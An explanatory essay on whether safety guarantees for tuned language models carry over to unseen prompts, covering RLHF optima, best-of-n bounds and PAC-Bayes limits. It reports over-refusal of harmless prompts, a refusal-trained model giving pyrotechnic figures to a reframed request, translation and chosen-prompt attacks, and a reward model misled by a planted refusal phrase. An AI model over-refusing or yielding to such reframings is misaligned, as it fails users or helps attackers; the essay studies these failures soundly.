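# Do guarantees about a tuned language model's answers transfer to unseen prompts?

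## What does a guarantee about a tuned model promise, and for which prompts?

A large language model is a computer program that reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a text in response. Developers first pretrain the model to continue text, using an enormous collection of mostly web pages. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of prompts so that it answers questions, keeps to a certain manner and refuses requests for harmful help. The fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the number of prompts people later type, and the test sets are often even smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. So nobody has tuned or tested a model on most of the prompts it will receive, and any guarantee about its answers to them rests on an inference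 from the prompts that were checked.

### Models, tuning and refusals

Put the same question to a model twice and the answers will often differ, because the program usually picks its words partly at random. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define a language model in a way that allows for this: it is a map that takes each prompt $x$ to a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words), each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

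$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The tuned distribution for a prompt is the model's distribution over answers after fine-tuning. The reference model is the model before the tuning step under discussion. Each prompt has its own distribution, but a single set of internal numbers, the parameters, produces all of them. Most of the difficulty with unseen prompts arises because changing the parameters to fix the answer to one prompt generally shifts the answers to others too, by amounts that nobody specified.

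Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts with such answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each answer more probable given its prompt. They minimise the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the collection, the same kind of loss as in pretraining, except that they usually exclude the prompt's own tokens from the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect with a question about the capital of France. A model fresh from pretraining may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, whereas a tuned model answers that it is Paris. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 used about a million.

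For many qualities, nobody can write down the one right answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from such comparisons to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The usual version assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. The model is trained to give scores that make the recorded choices likely. Only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A reward model is itself a fine-tuned network with a limited set of training prompts, so its scores on unfamiliar prompts are also extrapolations.

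Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the score to use. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and pushing it too high spoils the model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt the aim is to maximise

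$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions agree. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. The problem has an exact closed-form solution for any prompt, but training uses only the prompts in the dataset. InstructGPT had 31,000 prompts for this stage.

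Refusal training applies these methods to a single rule, that the model should not help with harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers add harmful prompts with polite refusals to the supervised set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mixed 1,000 such pairs with 20,000 ordinary examples. Two of its three models then refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75%. But the models also over-refused, rejecting over 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

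Researchers partly understand why refusals spread to harmless prompts. A training step on one prompt changes the answer probabilities on another roughly in proportion to a similarity computed from the model's gradients (the directions in which training would push its parameters). Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful were close by this measure throughout training, though they tracked only 25 of each. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, blame cues in the training data, some of them innocent, that come to trigger a refusal wherever they appear. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute part of the problem to the stock refusal sentence. Models that they trained only on the explanation for refusing made fewer false refusals and were about as safe. On any of these accounts, a model could correctly refuse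 a thousand training prompts because it had learned to react to the word "kill" rather than to harmful intent.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also answer one it should decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 declined a blunt request for the figures needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge, but supplied them when the request read like an engineering exercise. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward in the reinforcement learning stage to a safety score for the answer multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a refusal is one of several acceptable answers.

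It makes sense, then, to define failure by the answer as well. The failure rate at a prompt $x$, written $p(x)$, is the probability that an answer to $x$ breaks the rule under study, for instance by giving real help with something the model should refuse. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and one can estimate it by giving the model the same prompt many times.

### Four ways for a prompt to be new

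Theorems about unseen prompts nearly always assume a prompt source, which is a probability distribution from which prompts are drawn. This is an idealisation, since people don't type at random, but without it we couldn't say what a sample of prompts represents.

Unseen prompts differ least from the tuning prompts when both come from the same source. Suppose a company logs 10,000 customer questions, tunes a model on a random 9,000 and holds back the rest. The held-back questions are new to the model, but only chance separated them from the others. Prompts differ more when their source only overlaps with the old one. Next winter's customers, for example, might ask many of the same questions in different proportions, with more about heating and fewer about holidays. A statistician can still reason from the old sample by giving more weight to its heating questions.

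Reweighting the training sample can't extend a guarantee to new prompts from a source that doesn't overlap with the training source. If every training prompt was in English and every new one is in Korean, no reweighting of the English sample will produce a Korean prompt. Good behaviour sometimes carries over anyway, but that happens because of how the network represents language, and a sampling argument can't explain it. Prompts from overlapping and disjoint sources both count as shifted prompts, though the mathematics is very different in the two cases.

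Finally, someone may choose a prompt because it makes the model fail. The prompt need not look strange, and the original source might even have produced it. But a person who tries a thousand prompts and keeps the worst is picking the one with the largest $p(x)$, which may be far above the average over a source of prompts.

A source can also shift when users do nothing differently. Products usually place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and the model reads both as one text. A guarantee therefore has to specify the system prompt to fully specify its source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% were harmless with the one used on the claude.ai website. The failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, with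 the same model parameters.

### What a guarantee can bound

An average guarantee bounds the failure rate over a named source $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

Most published safety figures are estimates of an average like this one. An every-prompt guarantee requires $p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for each possible $x$, including prompts that an attacker picks. It is much stronger than the average guarantee and implies it for every source of prompts, because no average can exceed the maximum.

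We can infer only a little about single prompts from the average. By Markov's inequality, if the average failure rate is $\varepsilon$, at most a share $\varepsilon/t$ of prompts under $D$ can have a failure rate of $t$ or more. If the average is 0.1%, then at most 0.2% of prompts can fail at least half the time, and at most 0.1% can always fail. The inequality doesn't identify these prompts, so a user with unusual prompts can't tell from it whether theirs are among them.

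A relative guarantee bounds how far one model's answer probabilities can be from another's. Suppose that at some prompt the tuned model makes no answer more than ten times as probable as the reference model does. Summing over all the rule-breaking answers shows that its failure rate there is at most ten times the reference's. If the reference fails on 0.01% of answers, the tuned model fails on at most 0.1%. If the reference fails on 20%, the bound is 200%, which every model satisfies. The usefulness of the guarantee at a prompt therefore depends on how often the reference model fails there. The KL penalty in RLHF is a term in the training objective that penalizes distance from the reference model. Developers evaluate that objective on training prompts, so the penalty by itself gives no bound on other prompts.

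Average guarantees are usually stated "with 95% confidence", which refers to the drawing of the test sample. If testers repeatedly drew a fresh set of prompts and computed a bound from each set in the same way, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. The remaining 5% allows for unlucky samples, but not for the possibility that the test prompts came from the wrong source. Readers easily mistake the 95% for a share of prompts or answers, or for the chance that the next answer will be safe.

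Even with the right source, the interval could describe either of two kinds of accuracy. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Claims about unseen prompts need an interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions made the list. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

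Anthropic's figure of 94.67% has a margin of 0.73 points either way. The test behind it covers 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), so the margin doesn't apply to requests in Swahili, for example. It doesn't apply to requests from determined attackers either, which Anthropic reports on separately. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and found no universal method of defeating them. This is useful evidence about prompts chosen to defeat the safeguards, but it falls well short of a guarantee for every prompt.

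### One failure rate, two models

Two imaginary models each have a failure rate of 0.1% over the same source of prompts. The scattered model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any prompt. The concentrated model always fails on prompts in one language, which make up 0.1% of the source, and never fails on any others.

A tester draws a prompt, collects one answer and marks it as pass or fail. The scattered model fails with probability 0.001. The concentrated model's chance of failing is the chance of drawing a prompt in that language, which is also 0.001. Over 10,000 independent draws, the number of failures follows the same binomial distribution for both models, with ten expected. The tester therefore cannot use the count to tell the models apart, and a larger test of the same design would not help, because it would only estimate their shared failure rate more precisely.

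To tell the two models apart, the tester has to record more than the number of failures. Recording the language of each failed prompt would quickly reveal the difference, but only if the tester thought to check language. Running each prompt many times works without having to guess what the failed prompts have in common. On the scattered model, every prompt fails about once in a thousand tries, while on the concentrated model a prompt fails either every time or never. Jones and colleagues define a worst-query risk, the largest $p(x)$ among $n$ sampled prompts, which also differs between the two models. For the scattered model it is 0.1% for any $n$. For the concentrated model it is 100% if the sample includes a prompt in the bad language and zero otherwise. A sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of including at least one.

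The difference between the two models doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the total number of failures, as long as prompts keep coming from the original source. Once the source changes, the models' totals diverge.

| Prompts in use | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the test | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| None in the bad language | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10% in the bad language | 0.1% | 10% |
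| All in the bad language | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chosen by someone who knows the weakness | 0.1% per attempt | 100% |

The concentrated model is better for people who never use that language, but an attacker needs to translate a harmful request only once to get a harmful answer. The two models have the same average guarantee, but the scattered model meets an every-prompt guarantee of 0.1%, while the concentrated model meets none below 100%. Even with the scattered model, someone who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, so the bound on each answer does not cap an attacker's chance of success over many attempts.

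Real models fall somewhere in between. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small failure rates above zero, and that the few prompts with the highest rates often account for much of the risk in use. Fable 5.1's results are also uneven. On the test without a system prompt, it came 1.67 points behind Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to one of the 16 policy areas, illegal substances. A customer who runs a drug-advice line would therefore get rather different results from one whose users never raise the subject, though both would read the same average.

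An average guarantee therefore applies almost by definition to new prompts from the same source as its sample, provided the sample was large enough. For every other combination of guarantee and prompt, we have to work out whether the guarantee still holds and how much weaker it becomes.

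## What do the formulas for the tuned distribution say about a new prompt?

When developers tune a model with a reward and a KL penalty, the best distribution for each prompt has an exact formula, and some firm guarantees follow from it. They apply to a new prompt only if the model's answers there really follow the formula, and training doesn't ensure that. The full objective includes an average over prompts:

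$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. A common value of $\beta$ is 0.1, the default for most experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

### Deriving the optimum

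Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that we may choose any distribution over its answers. Multiply the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that high-scoring answers gain on low-scoring ones. The products won't usually add up to one, so divide them by their sum, the normalizer $Z(x)$:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

The resulting distribution is

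$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

To see that no other distribution does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into the part of the objective that belongs to $x$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

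The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. As Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the proof needs only that property of KL and a finite $Z(x)$, not calculus. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning knew the formula years before anyone applied it to language models.

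The last equation also shows that any other distribution $\pi$ falls short of the maximum objective at a prompt by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *GIST*.

For two answers to the same prompt, the normalizer cancels, and the odds between them change by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards:

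$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring one answer a point higher than another multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Errors on an unfamiliar prompt therefore do damage only if they change the differences between scores, so a reward model can score every answer far too high by the same amount without harm.

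### Prompts with no weight in training

The full objective is a weighted sum of these separate problems:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x D(x)\, J_x(\pi).$$

If we could choose the distribution for each prompt freely, we would solve each prompt's problem separately. The weight $D(x)$ would change how much a mistake at $x$ affects $J$, but not which distribution is best there. But when $D(x) = 0$, the prompt drops out of the sum. $J$ then has the same value whether the model always refuses or always complies at that prompt, so the objective does not favour $\pi^*$ over either behaviour.

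Careful statements of the result include this limit. Rafailov and colleagues give the optimum only for prompts in the training distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states it "almost surely", so it may fail on any set of prompts with total probability zero. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) states it for every prompt, but its derivation divides by the prompt's probability, so that probability must be above zero.

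This excludes almost all prompts, not only bizarre ones, because the training program averages over the prompts it has and not over the source they came from. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts shared all the weight at this stage. Every other prompt had zero weight in the sum that the program maximized, even an ordinary customer question from the same source that happened not to be in the log.

A trained network still gives some distribution of answers to an unseen prompt, and that distribution depends on how the network's parameters connect one prompt to another. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes two simple kinds of model that differ in this respect. A tabular model has a separate parameter for every pair of prompt and answer. If it starts as a copy of the reference model, training leaves the parameters for unseen prompts unchanged, so the model answers those prompts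 exactly as before. A linear model describes each pair by a list of features and scores it with a weighted sum, so changing one weight affects every pair with that feature, including pairs with unseen prompts.

A linear model that can only refuse or comply might have two features: whether the topic is dangerous, and whether the word "kill" appears. Suppose its one training prompt has both, refusing earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula then requires the log-odds of refusing to rise by 10 at this prompt, which any pair of weights that add up to 10 achieves. If the danger feature gets the whole 10, the log-odds also rise by 10 for dangerous requests without the word "kill", and don't change for harmless questions about killing a Python process. If the "kill" feature gets it all, the Python questions get the increase and the dangerous requests don't. Both solutions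 have the same value of $J$.

Gradient training that starts with both weights at zero would raise them equally, to 5 each. The odds of refusing would then rise by a factor of about 148 both on dangerous requests without the word and on harmless questions with it. We could not have deduced this compromise from the objective, because it depends on the training algorithm and the choice of features. A real network has far more features, and nobody picked them by hand.

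*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a model with zero loss on a certain regression objective matches the formula for the tuned distribution if two conditions hold. The training data must give some weight to every prompt and answer in question, and some setting of the parameters must reproduce the optimum. A new prompt fails the first condition by definition. The second is doubtful because, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) notes, the optimum may lie outside the set of distributions that a network can represent.

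Sharing parameters can also help. For linear models of this kind, Balashankar and colleagues prove that tuning with the KL penalty gives the same parameters as training on the reward and the original supervised examples together. This is some reason to expect the model to keep its old behaviour on prompts like those in the supervised set. But the theorem assumes that both stages draw prompts from the same source, and it gives no bound for prompts from any other source.

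Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and adjusts the network until this quantity predicts people's recorded choices between answers. The normalizer cancels, so nobody has to compute it. But the loss is still an average over comparisons for the training prompts, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how the tuned model behaves outside the training distribution.

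### Running a procedure afresh on each prompt

Best-of-$n$ sampling is one way to use a reward without training a network on it. The reference model generates $n$ answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. These steps are the same for every prompt, seen or unseen, so the formula for the resulting distribution doesn't involve $D$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for the case without ties. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The procedure returns $y$ when all $n$ answers score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower:

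$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The KL-regularized optimum can also be sampled by rejection sampling, a standard method. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, we draw an answer from the reference model, keep it with probability $e^{(r-R)/\beta}$, and otherwise discard it and draw again. The answers we keep follow $\pi^*$ exactly, on any prompt.

The drawback is the number of attempts, which averages $e^{R/\beta}/Z(x)$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average is about 1.25 if 80% of the reference model's answers earn full reward and the rest earn nothing, and about 22,000 if every answer earns nothing. A trained network needs much less computation per answer, but it loses the exact match on new prompts.

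Beirami and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote. They analyse the KL-regularized problem one prompt at a time, but in practice developers can only solve it averaged over a set of prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling loses its advantage in the same way if developers fine-tune a network to imitate the winning answers, as Meta did with Llama 2. The formula for $\pi^{(n)}$ need not describe that network's answers to a new prompt.

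### How far the probabilities can move

Suppose again that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ then lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, and so does $Z(x)$, which is an average of these factors. Dividing one by the other gives a relative guarantee for each answer:

$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

Adding up the probabilities of the rule-breaking answers gives the same limits for the failure rate. The guarantee holds for every prompt at which the answers follow $\pi^*$, however good or bad the reward is.

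The bound is also very loose at common settings. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model fails once in a million answers, the bound on the tuned distribution's failure rate is 2.2%. If it fails once in 10,000, the bound is about 220%, which is vacuous. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 0.1% would require a reference model that fails at most once in about 22 million answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 lowers the factor to 7.4, but makes the push towards high-scoring answers much weaker.

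The limit $R$ may not even exist. Mroueh observes that most reward models end in a linear layer that can output any number. Developers would have to cap the scores before they could use the bound.

Tasks with many steps add another difficulty because $R$ has to cover the total reward. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, for a random number of steps. The reference picks each action half the time. A run of $N$ steps that always takes the rewarded action is $(2p)^N$ times as likely under the optimum as under the reference, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-1/\beta})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is about a million after 20 steps, and it grows without bound as $N$ increases.

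Best-of-$n$ sampling has a simpler bound. The procedure can only return a harmful answer if at least one of the $n$ drafts is harmful. The chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance for a single draft, so

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) \le n\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the same holds for the failure rate. This argument makes no assumption about the scores, which could be random or malicious. With 16 drafts, a reference failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most 16 in a million. There is no matching limit in the other direction. The lowest-scoring answer wins only if it comes up in every draft, so its probability falls from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^n$.

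The KL divergence has a bound too. Beirami and colleagues prove that for every prompt

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 16 drafts the right-hand side is about 1.84 nats. Earlier papers had treated the expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can far exceed the true value. If the reference model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases. Their proof of the bound assumes that no two answers share a score and that the number of possible answers is finite. Mroueh proves the bound under weaker assumptions that allow ties.

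### What an average KL penalty leaves open

The KL divergence that developers often track during training is an average over prompts, so it can be small even when the divergence on some prompts is large. The averaging is easy to miss because, as *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) notes, the usual notation leaves it implicit.

Suppose the divergence averages 0.1 nats over 10,000 equally weighted training prompts. A single one of those prompts could have a divergence of 1,000 nats if the others had none. The average sets no limit on the divergence for a prompt outside the set. In the linear example above, changing the weights to 1,010 and −1,000 would leave the objective unchanged. The model would still match the formula exactly on the training prompt, but it would comply with practically every harmless question containing "kill" and refuse practically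 every dangerous request without it. Gradient training from zero wouldn't reach these weights, but for reasons other than the penalty.

Even a KL bound for the exact prompt we care about can be a weak guarantee. Raising the failure rate from one in a million to 10% requires a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats, if relative probabilities stay the same among the failures and among the other answers. Best-of-7 sampling can have a slightly larger divergence, up to 1.09 nats, but it multiplies a failure rate by at most seven. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a very large ratio on a small share of answers adds little to it. A limit on the ratio itself is much more useful for rare harmful answers.

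### One formula and three rewards

Suppose that the reference model answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability 0.2, that $\beta = 0.1$, and that the answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly. If the reward model gives 1 to harmless answers and 0 to harmful ones, the harmful probability becomes

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,e^{10}} \approx 0.00001.$$

At a new prompt, the reference model may be equally risky while the reward model gives harmful and harmless answers the same score. The exponential factors then cancel, and the probability of a harmful answer stays at 0.2. If the scores are reversed at a third prompt, the factor $e^{10}$ multiplies the weight of the harmful answers, and their probability rises to about 0.9998.

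| Reward at the prompt | Harmful probability under $\pi^*$ | Harmful probability with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1, harmful 0 | 0.00001 | 0.000000000007 |
| Both the same | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless 0, harmful 1 | 0.9998 | 0.97 |

The formula is exact in every row, but only the first row describes a safe model. The relative guarantees also hold in every row, but with a reference failure rate of 0.2 both upper bounds exceed 100%. The KL penalty does little to prevent the bad outcome. Raising the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.9998 adds about 1.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.16, and increases the reward by about 0.8. The objective contains only these two terms, so its optimum has the higher failure rate.

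Most errors in a reward model will be less extreme. If harmless answers lead by 0.5 points instead of 1, the probability of a harmful answer is about 0.17%, and with a lead of 0.1 it is 8.4%. Keeping it below 0.1% at this prompt requires a lead of at least 0.55. A guarantee for new prompts therefore needs a lower limit on the lead at those prompts, where the scores come from a reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons.

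Balashankar and colleagues show how such a model can go wrong. They put the phrase "Sorry, I can't help you with that" at the start of the preferred answers in a harmlessness dataset and trained reward models on the result. For the test, they moved the phrase to the answers people had rejected. A reward model that had learned only to look for the phrase would get every training pair right and every test pair wrong, as in the third row of the table. Calibrated reward models replace each raw score with the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. They were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones. But calibration can't repair a ranking that is already backwards, because it preserves the order of the scores.

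## How much do learning-theory bounds promise for new prompts from the same source?

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and a tuned model learns from a finite set of prompts. Learning theory can extend results on those prompts to new ones if they come from the same source. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the gap between a model's results on its training sample and its average result over the source. The theorems are sound, but the limits they give for fine-tuned language models are mostly far too high to support a target such as a 0.1% failure rate.

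### Counting the models that training could have chosen

Write $h$ for a model, meaning one setting of all the parameters, and $R(h)$ for its failure rate averaged over the source. Developers can't observe $R(h)$. They can draw $n$ prompts independently, collect one answer to each and compute the share of failures, $\hat R(h)$. If they settled on $h$ before drawing the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

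$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample, 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 60,000 prompts the square root is 0.005, or half a percentage point.

Training breaks the condition, because it picks $h$ for doing well on those very prompts. Among many candidate models, a few will look better on the sample than they really are, and training tends to find them. The remedy is to make the bound hold for all the candidates at once. With $M$ candidates, we allow each one a chance $\delta/M$ of an unlucky sample, so that the total chance of any bound being wrong is at most $\delta$:

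$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Training can now use any method to choose among the candidates. The margin depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, so a million candidates raise it from 0.5 points to 1.2. Theorists call a result of this form "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because it holds with probability $1-\delta$ and gives the failure rate approximately.

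The candidates can have unequal shares of $\delta$. Before seeing the sample, we give each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to one, and allow its bound a chance $\delta P(h)$ of failing. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln M$, and models with larger weights get tighter bounds. We can base the weights on compressed file size. A model that compresses to $b$ bits can have a weight of about $2^{-b}$, which makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ about $0.69\,b$. If two models have the same training results, the one that compresses to fewer bits therefore has the better guarantee.

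### Prior, posterior and PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single models to distributions over models. The prior $P$ is a distribution over parameter settings that developers fix before drawing the sample. The posterior $Q$ is another such distribution, which they may choose after training, for example the tuned parameters with a little random noise added. In the form given by Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, the standard bound is

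$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a model drawn at random from $Q$, $R(Q)$ is the average failure rate over the source and $\hat R(Q)$ is the average failure rate on the sample. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the bound is nearly the same as the one for weighted candidates.

The KL term here compares two distributions over whole models, while the KL penalty in RLHF compares two distributions over answers to a prompt. A small value of one doesn't imply a small value of the other.

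For fine-tuning, the obvious choice is a prior centred on the reference model. Developers had that model before they drew the tuning prompts, so they pay only for the change that tuning makes and not for everything the model learned in pretraining. (If the tuning prompts were already in the pretraining data, the prior isn't independent of the sample and the bound fails.)

### 60,000 prompts and a target of 0.1%

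Suppose that a team tunes a model on 60,000 prompts, that the posterior ends up 1,000 nats from the prior, and that the team wants 95% confidence. The standard bound then adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000 + \ln(60{,}000/0.05)}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.092,$$

or about 9 percentage points, to the training failure rate. Even if the model never failed in training, the guarantee would be a failure rate of at most 9%.

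The square root is wasteful when failures are rare. A model with a true failure rate of $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ independent prompts without a failure with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to the model's allowance $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound for any model with no training failures:

$$R(h) \le \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n} = \frac{1{,}000 + 3}{60{,}000} \approx 1.7\%.$$

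Madras and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin that also allows for a few failures. With $K = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$, it is

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat R(Q)\,K}{n}} + \frac{2K}{n}.$$

In this example it gives 3.4% if there were no training failures and 4.0% if the training failure rate was 0.1%.

| Bound, with no training failures | Limit with 60,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
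|---|---|---|
| Standard PAC-Bayes | 9.2% | about 510 million |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 3.4% | about 2 million |
| Single model, zero failures | 1.7% | about 1 million |

The lowest of these limits is still 17 times the target, so this argument can't rule out a failure rate of 1.7%. That isn't evidence that the model fails often, since its true failure rate could be far lower.

Real fine-tuning takes far more than 1,000 nats to describe. That is about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, roughly the size of a long text message. For the bound to reach 0.1% with 60,000 prompts, the whole effect of tuning would have to fit into 57 nats, or about ten bytes. Even a small add-on of a million parameters, stored at four bits each, takes about 2.8 million nats to describe, which makes every bound in the table vacuous. Testers who draw fresh prompts after training avoid this penalty because the model is already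 fixed.

The 60,000 prompts also have to be independent draws. If a team writes 600 harmful requests and has a program reword each one 100 times, it has 60,000 prompts but much less information about what users ask than 60,000 independent draws would give.

### Bounds that researchers have computed for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The bounds concern pretraining rather than refusals. Each data point is a web document, and one loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives each next token. That loss can be infinite, which the theorem doesn't allow, so Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also bound the top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable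 guess is wrong.

Getting the description short enough required training the model in an unusual way. Its parameters equal a random starting point plus a change, and a short list of numbers determines that change. Only that list, rounded and compressed, counts towards the model's size. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound on top-1 error is 96.41%, against 99.99% for random guessing. The bound on the other loss is 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing.

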